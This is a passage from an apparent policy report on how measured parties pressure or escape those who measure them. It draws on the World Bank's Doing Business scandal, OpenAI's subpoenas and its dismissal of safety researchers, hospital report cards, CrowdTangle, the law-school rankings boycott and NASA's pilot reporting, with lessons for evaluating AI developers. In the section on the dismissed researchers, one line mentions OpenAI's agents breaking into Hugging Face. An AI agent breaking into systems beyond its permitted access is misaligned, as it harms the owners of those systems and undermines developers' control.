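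*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the law firm WilmerHale's report for the World Bank, describes how China's position changed. In 2017 the bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that the country's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China fell to 85th because countries ranked near it had improved more. A team leader approved that draft for printing on 16 October. Over the next few days, senior managers and the team considered several ways to raise China's rank.

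| Option | China's rank | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data as well | Not calculated | The team collected no data there |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | Higher | Rival countries would have risen too |
| Change three of China's data points | 78 | The bank published it |

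A small group of team leaders chose the three data points, looking for ones that were open to "reasonable question" and would do the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, which the team had at first declined to give full credit. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same law, so a more generous reading would not change any other country's data. The three changes added nearly a point to China's score and raised it seven places. China therefore ranked 78th in both editions, which gave readers who compared them no reason for suspicion.

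A draft list for the 2020 edition of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, one of the report's founders and by then a director at the bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was buying advisory services from the bank, some of them on the rules that the report scored, and Djankov had predicted in a speech in Saudi Arabia that its results would improve. He also had the team ignore three of Azerbaijan's reforms, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points and took it off the list. He brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score further.

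Staff told the investigators that they could not challenge an order from the president or chief executive without risking their jobs. Nearly all interviewees described the team under Djankov as deeply troubled, and some said that he ruled "by terror and intimidation". According to the investigators, he told a team meeting that he had connections in the bank's ethics office and would hear about any complaint. People on short contracts were the most afraid, because some would have lost the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. The team took its concerns to the department's managers only after Djankov left.

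Jim Yong Kim, the bank's president in 2017, said that his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to raise it, and the investigators found no proof that he ordered any improper change. Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved and said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings. By then she ran the International Monetary Fund, whose board decided in October 2021 that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. Djankov said he had not revised the 2018 edition and did not remember approving the changes by email with the words "Excellent work". The investigators did not believe him, partly because the bank's door records showed he was in Washington at a time when he said he was in London. He defended his treatment of Azerbaijan as correct, but conceded that he might have introduced the new method too soon.

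The investigators reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people, so their account of who changed what is well supported, but they inferred much of what Kim and Georgieva wanted. They did not determine whether the altered figures were less accurate than the originals, a question earlier reviews at the bank had examined.

The World Bank disclosed irregularities in the two editions in August 2020 and announced corrections that December (World Bank, 2020). It ended the series on 16 September 2021, the day it released the law firm's findings (World Bank, 2021).

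The blog Conversable Economist (2021) summarised the affair by saying that insiders, under pressure from a national government, had put pressure on researchers. Machen and colleagues are more careful, and stress that they do not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, since governments often complained about their rankings. If they are right, a party being measured can get the result it wants without breaking any rule, as long as the measurer's managers are afraid to disappoint it.

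### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from restructuring its business. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, according to NBC News.

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigned for California's SB 53. He wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a demand from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. He said OpenAI had asked him for a record of the journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Both men saw the demands as intimidation.

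Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding its opponents and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He added that subpoenas are routine in a lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation fits the questions about money quite well. It justifies the demand for Calvin's messages with legislators less well, because a list of donors would have shown who paid for Encode's work. Whatever OpenAI intended, the demands gave its former employees a reason to hesitate before talking to either group. Former employees are often the only people who can tell an outsider what a system card left out.

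### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A developer's own employees can also do the measuring. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluation organisation METR during its investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three in the autumn of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, dates the first report of the dismissals to 1 October, when OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

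The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. Balesni said that OpenAI suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had helped METR with the investigation as a contractor. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information.

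| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
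| Wang | Opening an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported the accident within minutes |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also deny being The Information's source. They warn that abrupt dismissals for conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders. Korbak said some colleagues had already told him they were afraid.

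OpenAI rejects this account. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (quoted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It also told the US broadcaster NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR story published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not published specifics, saying that employment matters are private, and has not publicly named METR as the recipient of anything confidential.

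An outsider can't settle this dispute. The timing looks bad because two of the three had just helped expose an episode that badly embarrassed OpenAI, and all three had publicly voiced alarm about AI. But a company that finds evidence of a leak would investigate whoever talked to the suspected leaker, and safety researchers are the people who talk most to safety organisations. One fear raised in the letter was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

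Whichever side is right, employees who don't know why three colleagues lost their jobs will avoid anything that resembles a possible reason, including legitimate calls to an evaluator. Clear rules would help without exposing anyone's private affairs. At the World Bank, staff could not show investigators a written rule against Djankov's late change of method. The lack of a rule made the change easier for him to order and harder for them to refuse. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff access to its offices and systems, it told employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Employees can check that list before answering a question.

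### Exit agreements and internal editing

A developer can also restrict what people say after they leave. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024) reported that in June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of using non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had given up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. By June, OpenAI had already said it would drop the terms and release former employees from them, and its chief executive had said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and told the people affected they were free to speak. That October it promised not to use such terms in ways that would discourage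 people from raising safety concerns.

These agreements are hard to detect because a signer who stays silent looks the same as someone with no complaints. Some also forbid the signer from mentioning the agreement. Someone relying on a developer's reports can ask for its standard exit terms, and ask whether they bind people who left before the terms changed.

Whistleblowing policies, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, explain where an employee can take a concern and what protects them afterwards. Even a good policy on reports to a compliance office or regulator, along with any legal protection, may not cover how freely an employee can speak to an outside evaluator. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set this out.

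Some pressure comes earlier, when researchers want to publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report that at least two people left OpenAI's economic research team because the company had become reluctant to publish unfavourable findings. Kwon told staff in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. This could describe either censorship or an ordinary argument about priorities. An outsider would need to see a paper that OpenAI held back to know which.

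### When the measurer has interests too

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But it can't investigate a developer's internal systems without permission, and a developer that dislikes one investigation can refuse the next. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share, and an evaluator that wanted only to please the developer would probably have kept quiet about that. If an evaluator never reports a limit on its access or a disagreement with the developer, it may be worried about losing access.

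Assessors can have financial ties to a developer besides fees. OpenAI's November group of assessors includes Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's task is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve their models, which he thinks resembles contract work. That work may be useful, but readers should give Goodfire's published findings less weight as an independent check. World Bank staff had a similar worry about the bank's advisory services, because the bank wanted its paying clients to rise in its own ranking.

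People also move between the two sides. METR has since hired Greenblatt, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that one of the economists who left OpenAI now works there too. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors. A former employee may go easy on old friends or be hard on an old employer, so these ties don't predict the direction of any bias. The field is small, so banning such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Evaluators can instead disclose them and keep people off assessments in which they have a personal stake.

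Campaign groups have the opposite conflict of interest. The Future of Life Institute, which grades nine AI companies, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence. It therefore has a motive to find companies' safety practices inadequate. Using outside experts reduces the problem, but the institute chooses both the experts and the indicators. A company that drops a pledge to pause will lose marks even if it sincerely thinks unilateral pauses are a mistake. Readers can deal with this by separating the evidence from the grade. Anyone can check whether Meta publishes a whistleblowing policy, but the difference between a C and a D depends on what the grader thinks a company owes the public. Readers can likewise check OpenAI's system cards for the risk tiers that the Midas Project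 said were missing, without having to trust the group.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers reopen a result after the measurer has approved it | China in *Doing Business 2018* | Someone found a real error |
| The measurer changes its method late, knowing whose score will fall | Azerbaijan in *Doing Business 2020* | The new method is more accurate |
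| The measurer sells services to those it measures, or they want to buy it | Saudi Arabia's advisory contracts; Goodfire | Both need the same rare expertise |
| Staff raise concerns only after a manager has left | Djankov's team | They had not understood the problem earlier |
| Lawyers demand a critic's contacts and messages | OpenAI's subpoenas | The lawsuit turns on who is coordinating with whom |
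| A company dismisses people who worked with an outside evaluator and publishes no specifics | OpenAI in 2026 | They broke a rule, and the company is protecting their privacy |
| Someone gives up money to be free to speak | Kokotajlo | The terms are a standard form that nobody enforces |
| Researchers resign over what they may publish | OpenAI's economic research team | The work was weak, or outside the team's job |
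| An evaluator never mentions a limit on its access | None of the cases above; METR did the reverse | It saw everything it asked for |
| The grader campaigns on the question it grades | Future of Life Institute | It knows the subject and is open about its views |

Every sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so one alone should prompt a question. Two other things that happened at the World Bank are much harder to excuse. The team leaders looked for data points that would improve China's rank, and staff said Djankov warned them that he would find out who complained. Outsiders seldom see such things, but they can ask a measurer to keep a dated record of every change made after the first complete draft, with the reason and the name of the person who requested it. Such a record at the World Bank for October 2017 would have shown three changes to one country's data, all in its favour,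 within days of a leader sending the report to the printer.

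## Comparing with schemes that faced revolt by those they measured

Managers inside the World Bank distorted the results of *Doing Business*, and the bank then closed it. Hospitals, law schools and a technology company have openly fought being measured. When a scheme closes after a revolt, it may have closed because the objectors defeated it, because it measured badly, or because buyers never used it. Designers of a scheme for AI developers need to know the reason, because legal protection helps a scheme withstand opposition but doesn't fix a bad measure.

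### Codman's end results and the burned list

Ernest Codman, a surgeon at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, wanted hospitals to find out whether their treatments had worked. In his "end result" system, staff kept a card for each patient with the symptoms, the diagnosis that guided treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the patient's condition each year afterwards. When the result was less than perfect, a reviewer marked the likely cause. *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (Codman, 1918) used codes for errors of skill, judgement, care and diagnosis, for the patient's disease or refusal of treatment, and for "calamities of surgery" that nobody knew how to prevent.

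Under Codman's scheme, each hospital would supply its own data. He wanted trustees to audit the results as they audited the accounts, and he conceded that readers had only his word for the report on the small private hospital he opened in 1911. The report covered 337 patients over five years, including the failures, and he gave away many copies. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a British review of his case notes, called their manner "extraordinarily frank".

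Codman blamed his colleagues' resistance on self-interest. Few surgeons outperformed the rest by enough to gain from a comparison, the analysis took time, and nobody wanted to pay for it. He also made enemies. In 1914 he resigned from the Massachusetts General, then applied to return as surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results had been better than the other surgeons' there. The next year, while chairing a medical society's meeting, he unveiled a cartoon of Boston's wealthy residents as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs towards Harvard's doctors. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) recounts that Codman lost friends, the society's chairmanship, his post as a Harvard instructor and part of his income.

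One good objection to Codman's comparisons of hospitals, whether or not his colleagues raised it, was that surgeons treat different patients and he had no method of allowing for this. He planned to operate only on patients he expected to help and to send the rest to the city's leading surgeons, so his results would have looked better than those of the surgeons who took his hardest cases. He partly saw the problem, since he thought small private hospitals ought to do much better than large ones. Donabedian writes that statistical adjustment did not occur to Codman, perhaps because he judged each case on clinical grounds, which didn't require it.

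Other doctors sent Codman few patients, and his hospital was on average no more than half full. When he came back from army service in 1919, it was closed and he was in debt. Codman blamed the war, and by his account the Massachusetts General had been keeping end-result cards before the war interrupted him. But patients hadn't demanded results. He believed they assumed that somebody was already looking into the matter. Opposition and the lack of public demand seem to have done more damage than any fault in the measure.

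The American College of Surgeons, a professional body founded in 1913, took up part of his idea. In 1918 it began inspecting hospitals that volunteered. Its surveyors collected the data themselves, checking for an organised medical staff, accurate records, safe facilities and suitable diagnostic and treatment services. According to the College, the standard fitted on one page. Of 692 hospitals with 100 or more beds, 89 passed, or about 13%. Some of the country's most prestigious hospitals failed. According to the College's timeline, its director announced the totals in New York on 24 October 1919, and the list of hospitals was burned at midnight in the furnace of the Waldorf Astoria hotel to keep it from reporters.

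The hospitals had no need to revolt because the College shielded them first. The public learned that most large hospitals were substandard but not which ones, so patients could not act on the finding.

The inspections survived. The College formally adopted its standard that December and expanded the programme, which in the early 1950s became the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. According to The Joint Commission (2025), a 1965 law treated accredited hospitals as meeting most of Medicare's conditions. This gave hospitals a strong reason to stay accredited. But Codman's central question disappeared. The standard checked whether a hospital had the means to give good care, and a hospital could pass without knowing how many of its patients recovered.

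Accreditation has had gaps even as a check on means. *Government report finds fault with Joint Commission* (Adams, 2004) describes a government audit of 500 accredited hospitals. The auditors found that state inspectors had identified problems at 157 of the hospitals, and that the Joint Commission's surveys had missed problems at 123 of those. The Commission called the study misleading.

### The federal death rates

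In March 1986 the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the agency that ran Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, named hospitals with unusually high or low death rates. In December 1987 it published rates for 5,971 hospitals. For each hospital, it compared the share of Medicare patients who died within 30 days of admission with the range it had predicted. The agency used its own Medicare records, so hospitals that disliked the results could not withhold the data.

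Hospitals and doctors objected that the predictions were poor. D Magazine reported that the American Medical Association called the data "primitive and inadequate at best". The critics had a strong case, at least about the first release. *Comments on HCFA hospital death rate statistical outliers* (Blumberg, 1987) found that the underlying records missed many deaths in hospital, more in some states than in others. Apart from the mix of broad diagnostic categories, the model had no measure of how ill patients were. One of its predictors was the share of patients in a category consisting only of people who had died of heart attacks. A hospital that lost more of these patients would therefore get a higher predicted death rate, which would make its actual death rate look less bad.

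Poor adjustment for how ill patients are can reverse a ranking of hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients. At the referral hospital, 400 patients are severely ill, and 20% of them die, as do 2% of the rest. At the local hospital, only 100 are severely ill, and 25% of them die, as do 3% of the rest. The referral hospital has a lower death rate in both groups, yet it has 92 deaths and the local hospital has 52. An agency adjusts for this by calculating how many deaths each hospital would have if its patients died at the two hospitals' combined rate for patients in the same group.

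| Share of severely ill patients that the records identify | Referral hospital: expected deaths (actual 92) | Local hospital: expected deaths (actual 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 72 |
| Half | 84 | 60 |
| All | 100 | 44 |

With complete records, the agency correctly finds that the referral hospital has fewer deaths than expected and the local hospital has more. If half of the severe cases are missing from the records, it ranks the two the wrong way round even after adjusting for severity. An agency's claim to have adjusted for severity should therefore be checked, and the measured party may be right to complain about it.

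Comparisons of AI developers need a similar correction, because the developer with the most users, or with models that can do the most harm, may well record more incidents than a careless rival with few customers.

HCFA responded to its critics. Before the 1987 release it took advice on its methods from academics, hospitals and consumer groups, and it let hospitals see their figures and add an explanation, which it printed in the report. About 45% of hospitals did, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, thought the later changes would make the results more valid, but said nobody had yet rigorously tested how many hospitals the method correctly identified as having problems with their care. *Evaluation of the HCFA model for the analysis of mortality following hospitalization* (Krakauer, Bailey and colleagues, 1992) tested the model against detailed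 clinical data on 42,773 patients at 84 hospitals.

Histories of hospital reporting usually give 1993 as the year the releases stopped, but the government's reasons are harder to establish than the hospitals' complaints. The hospitals could not leave the scheme, so their opposition could succeed only if they persuaded officials. The measure was weak enough to give officials a respectable reason to agree, but it was improving, and an agency that wanted to continue could have kept refining it.

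The idea of publishing death rates came back. NORC's *1993 Index Hospital Quality*, the basis of a U.S. News ranking of hospitals, listed the federal figures among its possible sources. From 2004 Medicare and the Joint Commission both published measures of hospital care, beginning with standard ones. Accredited hospitals had to submit the data, though *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* notes that a poor score did not affect accreditation. By 2014 Medicare's public website had more than 100 measures, including death rates adjusted for patients' risks. Most hospitals were required to report, according to *Describing the performance of U.S. hospitals by applying big data analytics*.

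### Cleveland Health Quality Choice

Employers, hospitals and doctors in Cleveland, Ohio, began planning a shared hospital report card in 1989 and published the first results in 1993. It covered deaths in hospital, length of stay, costs, caesarean births and patient satisfaction, and rated hospitals on several of these as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. Hospitals took part voluntarily and supplied the data. The Cleveland Clinic, the best-known hospital in the city, had a seat on the board.

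In early 1999 the Clinic withdrew and took its affiliated hospitals with it. In *Cleveland Clinic, related hospitals pull out of report-card project*, John Clough, the Clinic's chairman of health affairs, gave his main reason as "nobody used it". Taking part cost the Clinic $2 million a year. The Clinic had also complained for years that the programme underestimated the risk of death among the sickest patients and did not properly count patients transferred from other hospitals to specialist centres like its own.

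The complaint about transfers deserved an answer because it applies to the referral hospital in the worked example. Dwain Harper, who ran the programme, said his staff had tested extra variables and found that they didn't change the results. That is a fair reply if those variables measured what the Clinic thought was missing. In any case, Clough said the Clinic would probably have stayed if risk adjustment had been the only problem.

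Clough's claim that purchasers didn't use the reports is harder to judge. He said the Clinic had surveyed the organisations that contracted with it and found almost none that used them. Patrick Casey, who led a coalition of about 70 companies that bought health care in the area, said purchasers used the reports and discussed them often. Both could be telling the truth, since an employer can read a report and then choose the cheaper hospital, much as employers did with the health plans that stopped publishing their scores. Casey suspected that the Clinic had other motives but didn't name any.

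The two sides also disagreed about whether the programme had worked. Harper said that deaths from six major conditions had fallen by 30% across 27 hospitals. Clough attributed this to changes in medicine and the market that were happening everywhere. *Lack of Relationship Between the Cleveland Health Quality Choice Project and Decreased Inpatient Mortality* (Clough, Engler and colleagues, 2002) later argued the same point, though Clough, its lead author, had defended the withdrawal.

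Their doubt is also reasonable because the programme counted only deaths in hospital, and the average stay fell by almost 30% over the same period. A patient who dies on the eighth day after admission counts as a death if the hospital keeps patients for nine days, but as a survivor if it sends them home after five. The programme planned to correct this by publishing deaths within 30 days of discharge that spring, and local businesses were prepared to pay a surcharge for the work, but the Clinic left just before the change was due.

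One withdrawal did so much damage because hospitals had been merging. The Cleveland Clinic had absorbed the two Fairview hospitals in 1996 and the four Meridia hospitals in 1997. By 1999 it had nine hospitals, and when they left, 18 remained. The programme had seemed to have 27 independent members, but one owner's decision removed a third of them. The designer of a voluntary scheme should therefore count how many separate owners its members have, and recount after every merger.

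By early March the programme had cut its staff, and its directors were considering options from restructuring to dissolution. Most accounts say it ended that year. Little of the public report card remained. The Clinic moved to measuring its own care, starting with diabetes, and said it would publish nothing until it was sure the method was valid. Purchasers talked about asking the state to make hospitals release their data. The flaws in the measure seem to have mattered less than weak demand, which gave the Clinic its best argument for leaving, and the voluntary rules, which allowed it to leave.

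### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle counted the likes, comments, shares and reactions that public posts received on Facebook and Instagram. Meta owned the platforms, the tool and the data. Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* describes it as perhaps the first major tool from a large social network that let the public follow trends there in real time. Journalists and researchers relied on it heavily. In a letter quoted by MediaPost, members of Congress asked Meta to keep the tool and listed investigations that had exposed Russian-linked influence operations in Africa and identified threats to political candidates of both parties.

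Meta owned the tool it objected to. The tool had been exasperating Meta's executives for about four years, and the company argued that the tool's data could be incomplete or misleading, as Nieman Lab reported. The argument has some merit, since a count of comments doesn't show how many people saw a post, and a small angry group can produce thousands of comments. But only Meta had the viewing figures, so only Meta could have fixed the problem it was complaining about.

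Meta gave a different reason for closing the tool. In March 2024 it said it wanted to focus on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, that would help it meet new regulatory requirements. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, said in Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* that the explanation from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, rewrote history. She said Facebook staff had trained academics to use CrowdTangle and had been enthusiastic about them using it.

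Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, 12 weeks before the US presidential election. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reported that it did so despite pleas from researchers and journalists. A survey of CrowdTangle users, reported by Tech Policy Press, found widespread effects on their work, but it had only 36 responses, and people who depended on the tool were probably the most likely to reply.

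The Content Library outlasted CrowdTangle, and Platformer considers it better in some ways, but it is open to fewer people. According to The Washington Times (2024), applicants must belong to a university or to a nonprofit whose main purpose is scientific or public-interest research, so a reporter at a commercial newspaper would not qualify. The library covers Facebook pages, groups and events, but it includes personal profiles only if they are verified or have at least 25,000 followers.

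Meta closed CrowdTangle because it had come to prefer another arrangement and nobody could stop it. Lack of use can't explain the closure, and the faults in the data were fixable. Outsiders who study AI models through accounts provided by the developer are in much the same position as CrowdTangle's users were.

### The law schools' boycott of U.S. News

The U.S. News ranking of law schools based 40% of each school's score on reputation surveys and the rest on figures such as students' entrance-test results, their grades and the jobs they got. The schools supplied some of this data directly, but most of it was in reports they had to publish, in data from the American Bar Association, which accredits them, or in U.S. News's own surveys. Spivey Consulting's *Implications of Yale Law Withdrawing from the U.S. News Rankings* estimated that U.S. News could get about 10% to 14% of its data only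 from the schools.

Yale, which had ranked first since the U.S. News law school rankings began, announced on 16 November 2022 that it would stop taking part. Harvard followed the same day, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*, and more than 60 schools eventually joined them. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and said they penalised schools that supported public-interest careers, gave need-based aid and admitted working-class students. Berkeley's dean complained of "undesirable incentives".

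These objections were valid but incomplete. Espeland and Sauder had documented years earlier how the ranking distorted admissions. A ranking that gives a fifth of its weight to test scores and grades discourages schools from taking a chance on a promising student with a poor score. But U.S. News's executive chairman suggested that top schools wanted more freedom to admit students with lower scores in case the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action, according to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*. The boycott also fits Habryka's argument about leaders, who can fall in a ranking but can't rise. Lower-ranked schools were more reluctant to leave, as ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* reported, though they may simply have needed the publicity.

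U.S. News kept ranking every school. It rebuilt the formula around public data and gave less weight to its reputation surveys. It also cut the weight of entrance-test scores from 11.25% to 5% and of undergraduate grades from 8.75% to 4%, according to The Harvard Crimson. It put off dealing with other complaints, including those about need-based aid and help with loan repayments. Gerken told the New York Times that watching U.S. News make these decisions had only strengthened her own decision, and Yale stayed out. Other schools left after the changes, and one admissions consultant told Reuters that they had no reason to stay in once all the data would be public.

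The new ranking appeared late, in 2023, and Lat's *The New U.S. News Rankings* pointed out that Harvard had fallen. The boycotters had changed the measure, partly for the better, but could not end it. To stay independent of the schools, U.S. News had to give up the questions that only they could answer.

Index makers in AI already do something similar. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scored companies that had sent no report. The approach works less well in AI because developers keep much of the evidence on safety private, whereas law schools must publish a great deal to keep their accreditation.

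### Exit, control and law

| Scheme | Could the measured party leave? | Who controlled the data? | Legal backing | Could one large participant end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codman's end results | Yes, and most hospitals never joined | Each hospital | None | Only within its own walls |
| College of Surgeons survey | Yes | The College | None until 1965 | No hospital could, but the College destroyed the list itself |
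| Federal death rates | No | The government | A federal programme, which officials could stop | No |
| Cleveland Health Quality Choice | Yes | The hospitals | None | Very nearly: one owner took out a third of the hospitals |
| CrowdTangle | Yes, by closing it | Meta | None that kept it open | Yes |
| U.S. News law school ranking | Yes, but it still ranked them | Mostly public bodies and U.S. News | Accreditation rules require schools to publish much of the data | No, and more than 60 together could not |

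The quality of a scheme's measure doesn't explain whether the scheme survived. The U.S. News law school ranking survived its critics' opposition despite serious faults, while Cleveland's report card lost its largest member even as it was improving. U.S. News had an advantage because it could collect most of its data without the schools' consent. Independent data also protected the federal death rates from the hospitals, but not from a change of mind within the government.

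A safety survey of AI developers today looks more like Cleveland than like U.S. News, because it has few participants, each can refuse, and the largest hold most of the information readers want. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all declined the Future of Life Institute's next survey, the institute could still grade them, but readers would lose answers such as OpenAI's admission that it used models widely in-house before outside testing was complete.

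These cases are a biased sample, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often revolts succeed. They are well known because they ended in a quarrel or had a striking detail, such as the burned list or the ostrich. Many other schemes must have closed for lack of money, without notable opposition. Others continued through years of complaints. When Cleveland's programme faltered, a coalition of employers in California had an extensive report card on hospitals and medical groups, which gets far less attention. New York kept publishing its reports on heart surgery despite many of the same objections about sicker patients.

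## Finding out what kept other reporting schemes going

New York's hospitals could not withdraw as the Cleveland Clinic did, because the state required them to report data on heart surgery. American pilots have reported their mistakes to NASA for fifty years, though they have no general duty to do so. The nuclear industry has inspected its own plants since soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A scheme can also last without achieving much. The chemical industry's safety code lasted through the 1990s with little sign that it made its members pollute less.

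### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

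The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following spring. On its form, the FAA promised to take no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, the programme received no reports in its first six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, gives a milder account, in which reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over.

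Pilots had reason to doubt the FAA's promise. From 1968 to 1971 the agency had collected reports of near misses between aircraft. After about a year it revoked reporters' immunity, reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun adds that contributors to the FAA's research on near misses believed it had manipulated or omitted their data. The main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive pilots' reports.

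NASA had no power to regulate or punish anyone, and *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that NASA also wanted the reports for its own research on human error. The aviation organisations would not recommend the new system to their members until the FAA agreed that the database would not name airlines or aircraft models. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it handles reports today.

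1. *Screening for crimes and accidents.* NASA passes these reports to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, and to the FAA, with the reporter's name attached.
2. *Sorting.* Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send a warning without names to whoever is able to fix it.
3. *Asking questions.* An analyst may telephone the reporter, whose contact details are on a strip at the top of the form.
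4. *Removing names.* NASA returns the strip as proof that the person filed a report, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
5. *Storing the account.* Reports that analysts select for fuller study go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

Immunity has limits. The FAA can't use a report against anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can investigate and record a finding, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence as long as:

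- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to file, because somebody else may have seen it on radar.

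Under the original, broader waiver, one report protected everybody involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324 in the same period. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. His regional directors claimed to have learned nothing significant from the reports.

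Pilots and controllers protested, and so did the congressman who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA. He calculated that more than a quarter of the blocked cases were blocked because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. Under the compromise that followed, only the person who files a report gets the waiver, and the violation stays on their record. This weakened the protection but gave each person involved a reason to file their own report.

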